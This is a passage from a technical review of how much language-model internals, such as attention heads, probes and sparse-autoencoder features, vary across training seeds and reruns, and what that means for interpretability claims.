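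Seeds with similar accuracy still gave different answers to many questions. The researchers compared each seed's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning complete agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 62% of them. Kappa had been higher earlier, about 0.7 near step 1,000, but the researchers suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers.

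Two of the fifty runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. The team found them in three ways:

- Accuracy. For four benchmarks on which all models beat guessing, they converted each final score into standard deviations from the mean of its size group, and flagged anything more than two away.
- Training loss. Only these two runs had loss spikes, sudden rises in the error during training.
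- Training maps. They computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later fell back to an earlier one.

The accuracy rule can miss outliers in small sets of runs. In the ten-run probe example, the two low runs are only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would flag neither. A wider gap wouldn't help, because the low runs also inflate the standard deviation. The rule flagged both Pythia runs only because they were not equally bad on every benchmark. Van der Wal and colleagues call the rule a simple heuristic and note that a formal test would have needed more tasks.

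On the training maps, both outlier runs left the usual path long before their benchmark scores fell, which suggests that the problem lay in training itself and not in an unlucky set of test questions. But the maps would have saved little computing time as a warning system, because predicting a run's final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

In the part of the study closest to interpretability, Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, sentiment and topic. Scores rose quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. The trajectories at different model sizes were almost parallel, with an average correlation of 0.99. They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds.

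That conclusion is well supported for how much information a probe can extract, but less so for where and how the models store it. Each probe received a weighted mixture of all layers, with the weights fitted separately for each run. Two runs that hold the same information in different layers could therefore get the same score. Similarly, in Pythia-14M, heads that do the same job appear in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. The team measured how far the directions used by the probes moved between successive checkpoints of one run, but not between seeds. The graphs show means with a band of one standard deviation, so a reader can't tell from them how the two unstable runs performed.

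### Where variation between runs is harmless

Some researchers regard most of this variation as benign. Jordan (2023) argues for this view in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. After full training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, enough to decide many comparisons between methods.

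Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on the first half did barely better than average on the second. The best quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points. The differences between runs' scores seem to come from nearly independent errors on individual images. Treating each image as a separate coin toss, with a bias equal to the share of runs that get it right, gives a predicted standard deviation of test accuracy of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149.

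So the runs differ in their individual answers but are almost equally accurate overall. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, is about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy. The mean therefore hides very little if the only question is how accurate this training procedure is on such images. The 100 BERT models also have similar accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, and Jordan finds little variation in true accuracy between fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT that McCoy and colleagues used, when the test data resemble the training data.

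Jordan names two exceptions, unstable training and test data that differ from the training data. The examples above include both, since the two Pythia outliers had unstable training and HANS consists of sentences unlike those in MNLI. Zhao and colleagues also accept Jordan's result for data like the training data. In their MMLU experiments, the distribution of ordinary training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, but the distribution of MMLU loss did not.

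Interpretability research often falls under the second exception. Minimal pairs, swapped subjects and template sentences are useful because they separate explanations that are confounded in ordinary text, which also makes them unlike most of what the model saw in training. Even two runs with the same accuracy on every kind of data might compute their answers differently. The benign-variation argument therefore supports averaging scores on familiar data, but not assuming that the models behind those scores are interchangeable.

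Jordan's split also offers a way to check a suspicious spread in scores. The subject-tracking team could score its ten runs on two separate halves of the test sentences. If the same two runs score low on both halves, the difference comes from the models or the fitted probes rather than the choice of test sentences.

### When an averaged explanation belongs to no model

Averaging explanations from different training runs can produce an explanation that matches none of the models. Suppose one model's explanation gives three features the weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and another's gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The average weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, which rank the second feature first, although it ranks second in both explanations.

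*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) measures how far this happens in genomics, where researchers often average explanations over many fitted models and publish the top genes as a biological finding. The models, none of which are language models, distinguish tumour samples from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The main experiment uses logistic regression, which gives each gene a weight.

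The experiment covered 10,000 fits, one for each combination of 100 patient splits and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points but relied on partly different genes. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 fits and reported the top 50 genes as a panel. On average, the fit closest to a reported panel contained 41 of its 50 genes. For 43 of the 50 researchers, the panel combined the characteristic genes of both kinds of model more fully than any single model they had averaged.

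Some findings were lost entirely, such as the gene HMGCS2, which was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits but appeared in none of the 50 reports. The simulated researchers had mostly tried weaker penalties, so the models that relied on HMGCS2 were outnumbered in the average. When Bensmail shifted the range of penalties towards the strong end, most of the genes found only in strongly regularised models reappeared in the reports. This kind of average depends as much on which models someone chose to include as on what the models learned.

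In the second, worse case, Bensmail reconstructed a published workflow for predicting resistance to radiotherapy and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. The panel averaged from these refits, which is not the panel the original researchers published, shared 23 of its 50 genes with the closest refit, and none of its genes appeared in all 20. Differences between the patients used to compute the explanations do not account for this. The top-50 lists from two refits had a Jaccard index of 0.108 when the explanations were computed on the same 40 patients, compared with 0.887 for lists from a single refit explained on two separate groups of 40.

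Varying the regularisation strength or resampling patients is different from varying the random seed. Bensmail also trained a neural network on the tumour task with 100 seeds per split, and the result looks more like the ten-run example. The average cosine similarity between two runs' explanations was 0.857, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. With one of the two explanation methods, that average hid a small second group of runs in 79 of the 100 splits. About three runs in a hundred fell into this group, and their explanations pointed roughly the other way.

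The reversed explanations may not reflect reversed reasoning. The method explains the raw score for one class, and that score can change without affecting any prediction if the network adds the same quantity to the scores of both classes. The second method, which explains the predicted probability, found a single group. Researchers need to rule out a measurement artifact before treating a minority of runs as models with a different mechanism.

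Each gene keeps its identity from one fitted model to the next, so an average over models is at least well defined. For parts of a language model, such as attention heads, researchers have to match them across training runs before they can take a well-defined average.

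## Whether separately trained models develop the same mechanisms, and when

Head 3 of layer 5 in one run may not correspond to head 3 of layer 5 in another, because a layer sums the outputs of its heads and their order doesn't affect the sum. Layer numbers are more informative because each layer works on the output of the one before it, so swapping two layers would change the model.

The weights inside a head can also differ without affecting its behaviour. How much one token attends to another depends on the dot product of two vectors, a query for the first and a key for the second. Rotating all the queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so two heads can attend to exactly the same tokens even though their weights look unrelated. A comparison between runs therefore needs a quantity that has the same meaning in every run.

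### Matching heads across runs

Early work on seeds explained decisions in terms of input words, which are the same for every run and so can be compared directly. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten seeds each and used three explanation methods to rank the words of each test text by their importance to the decision. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds, although the accuracy of the convolutional classifiers typically varied by only about 1.5 percentage points. In one example, two classifiers confidently gave the same correct answer while attending to completely different words. Madhyastha and Jain asked whether an interpretation belongs to one trained model or to a class of models, a question that still applies to circuits.

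Attention patterns also refer to the input. A head's pattern for a sentence is a table with a row and a column for every token, and each cell holds the share of attention that the row's token pays to the column's token. The cell for "is" and "book" means the same thing in every run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used these tables to match heads:

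1. Run two models that differ only in seed on the same 100 prompts, and record every head's attention table.
2. Take one head of the first model and compute the cosine similarity between its table and that of each head in the same layer of the second model. Identical tables score 1, and tables with no attended cell in common score 0.
3. Average these similarities over the prompts and keep the best match.
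4. Repeat with every other run and average the best matches. The result is the head's stability.

A head whose best matches in three other runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a stability of 0.7.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far does a quite different job from one that attends only to the preceding token, but their similarity is 0.68 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of fifty. Part of the overlap comes from the first token, which can only attend to itself. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but some of the drop may come from the measure itself.

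### Unstable heads in the middle layers

The team trained 1,210 models from scratch, covering 24 designs with 2, 4 or 8 layers (50 seeds each) and two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small (five seeds each). The smaller models were trained on 2 billion tokens and the GPT-2 small models on 9 billion.

Stability was lowest in the middle of the network. In one eight-layer design, it averaged 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer designs the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the network. Allowing matches from any layer of the other run raised scores slightly, as any larger set of candidates would, but the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though heads from the middle matched neighbouring layers more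 often.

Bali and colleagues also compared the heads within each layer of a single run. Heads in the same layer were more alike in early and late layers than in middle ones. The team reports this as a separate finding, but it may explain part of the dip. Their method lets several heads share the same best match, so a good match is likely for a head in a layer of similar heads, while a distinctive head in a middle layer matches well only if it has a specific counterpart. The dip is therefore good evidence that distinctive attention patterns often do not recur closely, but weaker evidence that early and late heads each have a true counterpart.

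The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, considerably affected stability. The team trained every design with both Adam, a common optimiser, and AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step (weight decay). They had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations ranging from −0.03 to −0.84 across the 8- and 12-layer designs. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but had little effect on shallow models with MLPs. It barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models that differ in how reproducible their heads are, and the usual test scores would not reveal the difference.

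The most worrying claim is that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. The researchers measured each head's importance by setting its output to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated importance with stability across heads. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, which suggests that the most important heads in later layers are the hardest to find in another run. But the researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each comes from the 8 to 16 heads in one layer of a single run. These results justify a proper test of the idea but do not yet justify assuming that important circuits are usually irreproducible.

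Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more stable across seeds than the heads were. This would help explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs. However, Bali and colleagues compared the heads using cosine similarity and the residual stream using CKA, the similarity measure that Gröger and colleagues examined. The two measures have different chance levels, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

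Attention tables show where a head takes information from, but not what it passes on. Two heads with the same pattern could copy different properties of the token they attend to, one its grammatical number and the other its topic, so stability in this sense applies only to attention.

### When heads form and in which layer

Another way to match heads is to define a function in advance and look for whichever head comes closest to it. Trott did this for heads that attend to the preceding token. If Aₕ(i, i−1) is the attention that head h gives from token i to the token before it, a sentence of n tokens gives the head a score of

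Rₕ = [Aₕ(2, 1) + Aₕ(3, 2) + … + Aₕ(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token. Trott calculated this score for sentences from ten English stories of about a thousand words each. He used nine PolyPythia seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) and 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. For every model and checkpoint he recorded the highest score of any head.

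Earlier work gave some reason to expect regular timing. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. By Trott's summary, the circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes. Trott wanted to know what happens when the seed changes.

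In models of all four sizes, heads that attend strongly to the preceding token appeared at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed and size, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between two models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads reached higher scores.

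A correlation of 0.99 does not show that two curves rise at exactly the same time, because any two curves that stay low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The Pythia checkpoints are also too far apart at this stage to show small differences in timing, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The shared onset is still striking in a run of 143,000 steps. The training schedule may partly explain it, because the learning rate follows the same schedule in every seed and is still increasing early in training.

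The heads' position was less regular than their timing. In Pythia-14M, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Their relative depth varied even more between model sizes, with only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott notes that the timing results held up with other measures, such as the ratio of attention to the preceding token to attention to the current one, but the positional results did not. The evidence about position therefore depends more on how one defines the head.

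Trott did not test how the heads affect the model's predictions. A head can attend to the preceding token without contributing anything useful, so matching attention patterns are necessary but not sufficient for matching functions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that may help a model tell word senses apart. "Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", so the model has to combine the noun with the word before it. The researchers used 504 pairs of such sentences, each with human ratings of how closely the two meanings are related. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's activations for the ambiguous word. These distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the main run of Pythia-14M and 52% for that of Pythia-410M.

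In the 14M run, two heads in layer 3 began attending strongly to the disambiguating word at about the time performance improved. To test whether performance depended on these heads, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key weights to zero. On average over training, this removed 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than doing the same to two other heads in layer 3. In the 410M run, the corresponding difference was less than one point, and there was no detectable effect in the layer that performed best. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, some of which may perform the same function.

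They also tested how specific the two heads were by changing the sentences. When "kind of" separated the modifier from the noun, one head still attended to the modifier, while the other switched to the word now directly before the noun. When a verb indicated the noun's meaning instead, as in "swung the bat", mostly different heads responded. Calling the pair word-sense heads based on the original sentences alone would therefore have been an overclaim.

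The two heads also changed in importance during the run. Disabling one did more damage early in training, while disabling the other did more damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Two teams studying the same run at different checkpoints could therefore correctly name different heads as the mechanism.

They repeated the attention analysis, but not the interventions, on nine seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, the largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

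This agrees with Trott's result, but the two studies overlap. They use the same nine seeds, and in the original sentences the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun, where a previous-token head would attend anyway. One of the two heads in the main run behaved much like a previous-token head. The split between layers 3 and 4 may therefore be a single fact about Pythia-14M that both studies found.

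### How agreement between seeds changes during training

Researchers can also leave the components unmatched and compare what the models predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with five seeds at each of the five PolyPythia sizes, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that two runs, p and q, give to each possible next token s:

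KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

The divergence between two runs is zero when they make identical predictions. If one run gives "is" a probability of 90% and "are" 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. The average divergence over contexts and pairs of seeds fell and rose in four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the predictions look like |
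|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, with little regard to context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | First use of context, which differs between seeds |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | More stable use of context |

The models became better at predicting text throughout training, even during the third phase, when the seeds' predictions moved further apart. Seeds of larger models then converged again faster, while seeds of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. Seeds converged on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but remained further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agreed less at the end of training than before it began.

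Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence because correlation can be a misleading measure of how similar two models' predictions are. Two untrained models each assign nearly equal probability to all tokens, but the small random deviations in one are unrelated to those in the other, so their predictions hardly correlate even though they are nearly identical. Two models that both predict by word frequency can correlate almost perfectly although one is much more confident.

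How much seeds agree depends on the stage of training, so comparing them at several checkpoints is safer than at one. At step 256 the seeds agree because they have all learned word frequencies, so a comparison there would greatly overstate how much they share. This fits the shared default answers that van der Wal and colleagues suspected early in training. A comparison at step 2,000 would understate it for the larger models, whose seeds have not yet moved back together. For those models, a late checkpoint better shows what different seeds finally have in common, but waiting doesn't help for the smallest ones.

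Previous-token heads form at about the same time as predictions diverge most quickly, so a common mechanism can evidently appear in every seed while the models as a whole become less alike. Predictions slowly begin to agree again at around the point where models get better at using earlier text, an improvement researchers associate with induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training, but they only compared outputs and did not intervene on any head. They also warn that changes in the size of weight updates early in training may have affected the first phases.

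The pattern was broadly the same when models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The later divergence and slow return also appeared in the MultiBERTs, which have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

### Fine-tuning compared with its own reruns

Many studies compare a base model with one fine-tuned version and attribute the difference to the training method. If a second run of the same fine-tuning would have given a different result, part of that difference is due to the seed. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how large this part is. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in three ways:

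- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 900 examples of calling software functions.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

For SFT and DPO they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.37% of the model.

All these runs start from the same base, so the matching problem is milder. The researchers used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model to extract features from every fine-tuned version on 500 general texts. For each model, they drew a graph linking features in layer 14 to features in layer 22. The strength of a link is the average product of the two features' activations, and the graph keeps the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is one minus the Jaccard index of their sets of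 links.

| Fine-tuning | Distance from the base | Distance between reruns | Runs further from the base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0442–0.0452 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0317–0.0336 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
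| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0317–0.0367 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0 of 5 |

In the first row, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, and two SFT runs differed from each other in about 185. Someone with a single run would have attributed all 300 to SFT in general. The effect of SFT is still larger than the variation between reruns, and it recurred in a second model with a different set of autoencoders. For DPO, the distance from the base model is nearly the same as the distance between reruns. The GRPO runs learned their task, but their distance from the base model is no larger than the distance between reruns.

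Chen and colleagues also calculated how strong the evidence from a few reruns can be. If fine-tuning changed the graph no more than a rerun does, the base would be like one more run, and with k reruns each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. The chance that all k reruns are further from the base than from each other is therefore at most 1/(k + 1). With four reruns this is one in five, however large the gap, and reaching the conventional 5% level takes 19 reruns. The researchers later trained 20 SFT runs, all of which passed, giving a bound of one in 21. They also report that the SFT distance is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but they treat this only as a description of size. It can't be converted into a probability because the six distances among four reruns are not independent.

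The comparison between SFT and DPO gives stronger evidence with the same number of runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs with new seeds were further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the method made no difference, two groups of four would separate this completely by chance at most 1 time in 35. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the result compares two complete training recipes and can't isolate the effect of the objective.

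Training may have had an effect even if a trained model is about as far from the base as from its reruns, because all the reruns may share a change. If each GRPO run had replaced a completely different set of links, two runs would be about twice as far from each other as from the base. The distances are instead about equal, so the runs probably replaced many of the same links. The distances alone can't show whether these were links near the cut-off that almost any disturbance would remove, or whether the changes reflect something GRPO reliably teaches.

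Two other comparisons could easily have produced false findings. In the GRPO models, a few features received most of the link strength, which someone studying only one checkpoint might attribute to reinforcement learning. But the base model had the same concentration, with 1% of active features receiving 42.7% of the total. The researchers also withdrew a claim that the DPO effect grew with longer training. The counts had originally risen from 0 to 2 to 4 out of 4, but the base graph was built on a different type of graphics processor from most of the others, which alone can shift a graph by about as much as a new seed. When the researchers rebuilt all the graphs on one type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3.

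Even the clear SFT result concerns which features are active together, not how the model computes its answers. In a causal test on 4,816 new prompts, disturbing the features found only in the SFT graph changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as disturbing similar random features, so these features were important. But if SFT had built a new mechanism from them, they should have mattered more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the features found only in the base graph. They mattered less with graphs of 5,000 and 10,000 links, and the test with 2,000 links failed a quality check the team had set beforehand. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a reproducible change in structure but no change in mechanism.

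### The same function in different places

Models trained from different starting weights can differ greatly in structure and still compute the same thing. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that separately trained transformers contain equivalent low-dimensional mechanisms in nearly orthogonal subspaces, meaning that the directions each model uses are almost at right angles to the other's. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to right angles, so we would expect this if the mechanisms' locations were arbitrary. Some of these mechanisms matched the known structure of artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic. Equivalence is harder to establish for ordinary language, where there is no known solution to check the mechanisms against.

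*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried to align small transformers trained from different seeds by searching through changes that leave a model's function intact, such as rotations. After alignment, the outputs agreed closely enough to pass the test in three of four pairs. But the effects of removing each of ten components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds, and the weights failed to match in every pair. This suggests that models with nearly the same outputs can still use their components differently, although the search may have missed a better alignment.

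Function and timing therefore seem to vary less across seeds than location does, at least for simple attention heads in models of up to 410 million weights. The subject-tracking team can reasonably predict that its next run will develop heads that track the subject at a similar stage of training, but it should look for them in layers 4 and 6 as well as layer 5. The prediction about timing has the most direct support. The prediction about function still needs to be tested with interventions in several seeds, because Trott compared only attention patterns, and Rivière and Trott disabled heads in just one run of each size.

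## Variation that comes from retraining the interpretability tool

Retraining an interpretability tool can change the result even when the model stays the same, because many probes, like SAEs, start from random weights.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes with several seeds to predict parts of speech from each layer of ELMo, an early language model. The layers' accuracies were so close that the seed could change which layer came out best. Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the total number of bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver both have the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels using a fixed number of bits per label, trains a probe on it, uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block, retrains on both blocks, and so on. A label that the probe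 gives a probability of 95% takes −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits, while a label at 50% takes one bit.

A layer has a shorter description length, in bits, when the probe learns from it quickly, even if another layer eventually reaches the same accuracy. The layers' description lengths were well separated, and their ranking was the same for every seed.

A better score could solve the problem there because the labels were fixed in advance, which is not the case for an SAE.

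### Matching the features of two autoencoders

Each feature of an SAE has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is for a given activation, and the decoder vector is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another, or to none.

Suppose the subject-tracking team trains two SAEs, A and B, on layer 5 with different seeds, and each learns three features. The team calculates the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in A and every decoder vector in B.

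| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, plural subjects | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A2, plural nouns | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3, legal terms | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1, but a one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total similarity, which here pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.00. Keeping the most similar pair, A1 and B1, would give a total of at most 1.60. The algorithm has to pair every feature, even those with nothing in common, so the team also needs a similarity threshold for counting a feature as shared. Two of the three features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but only one does at 0.8.

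Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. In their SAEs, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same proportion of shared features, so the one-to-one requirement mattered less than it does in the example.

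A threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, a random direction has a similarity of only about 0.14 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring both matchings to agree is a weak test without the threshold. It varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. A pair from another SAE had a similarity of around 0.5, yet one feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

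### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds on the same MLP and measured how many features they shared. Two SAEs trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features. Two trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42%. In the Pythia comparison, the feature pairs fell into two clusters, one with high similarity and one with low, so an average similarity would have described few of the features.

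With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share was leveling off as more SAEs were added. Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might allow a check that the model never lies. If a third of the features in each SAE appear in no other, the absence of a deception feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none.

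A far smaller dictionary was much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences that the reasoning model ORZ-7B writes as it works through a problem. The paper retrained this SAE with five seeds and compared all ten pairs. On average, 93.3% of the features had a partner in the other SAE with a similarity above 0.7.

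The gap between 93.3% and 30% can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, because the models also differ and the small SAE works on whole sentences instead of single tokens. But dictionary size does matter, since Paulo and Belrose also saw overlap fall when they changed only the number of features on Pythia-160M. Letting the SAE use more features at a time also lowered the overlap.

Researchers disagree about what the decline means. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, and that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model does have a definite set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. A falling share is compatible with this if the number of shared features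 rises. The numbers of shared features in Paulo and Belrose's two comparisons were about 14,000 (42% of 32,768) and 39,000 (30% of 131,000), although the comparisons used different models.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Around 70% of the features in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. They took the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs above 0.7 and didn't require two separate matchings to agree. They also varied the size and the data rather than the seed, and they name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step.

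The type of SAE also matters. The standard type, with its penalty on active features, is known as ReLU. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k most active features for each token, setting the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 found over 90% of features shared. (Some reports of agreement have a simpler explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Matches between SAEs in that collection may therefore owe something to their common starting weights.)

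Features found in only one SAE can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested the explanations in two ways. In detection, a model must use the explanation to pick out the passages where the feature is active. In fuzzing, it must judge whether the feature is active on a highlighted token. Features found in more SAEs scored better on average, but many found in only one also scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for the contrast in scores, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

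### Features that change within a subspace that recurs

The fullest reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and gave every feature a score of its own. If Xᵢ of the other 95 SAEs contain a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to feature i, its estimated reappearance probability is

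pᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

They call a feature stable if the probability that a second SAE contains a match for it is at least 0.95, and unstable if that probability is at most 0.05. In this setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, so a second SAE would typically contain a match for about three quarters of the features. That is well above the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

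Gerasimov and colleagues then measured what each group contributes by removing either N randomly chosen stable features or 4N unstable ones from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed more unstable features to compensate for those features being active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely affected reconstruction quality. When the researchers fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2, removing unstable features also harmed next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones.

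The explanations also differed, with those for unstable features mostly describing spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the explanation alone whether a feature was stable.

This is reassuring for anyone who uses SAEs to describe a model's general behaviour, but less so for people doing safety audits, who are often looking for something rare. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so a feature could be crucial in a few contexts and still barely affect the loss averaged over ordinary text. The masking experiment can't distinguish such a feature from one that never matters.

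The second part of the reply is that two SAEs can span the same space with different features. Suppose SAE A has three features at right angles to one another, and SAE B has three features rotated within the same three-dimensional space, so that each has similarities of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 with those of A. At a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that much of the instability is of this kind.

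They have two main pieces of evidence:

- The directions that best summarise the unstable features of one SAE summarise those of another almost as well.
- A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder vectors in one SAE works about equally well in another, so the unstable features lie in a similar region each time.

The shared region is large, however. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so some agreement between seeds is guaranteed. The support for the claim therefore comes from an SAE's summary transferring to other seeds with little loss, not from the overlap itself. Consistent with this, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large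 Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had earlier reported that the features of two seeds differed individually, while one pair's feature spaces scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that ignores rotations.

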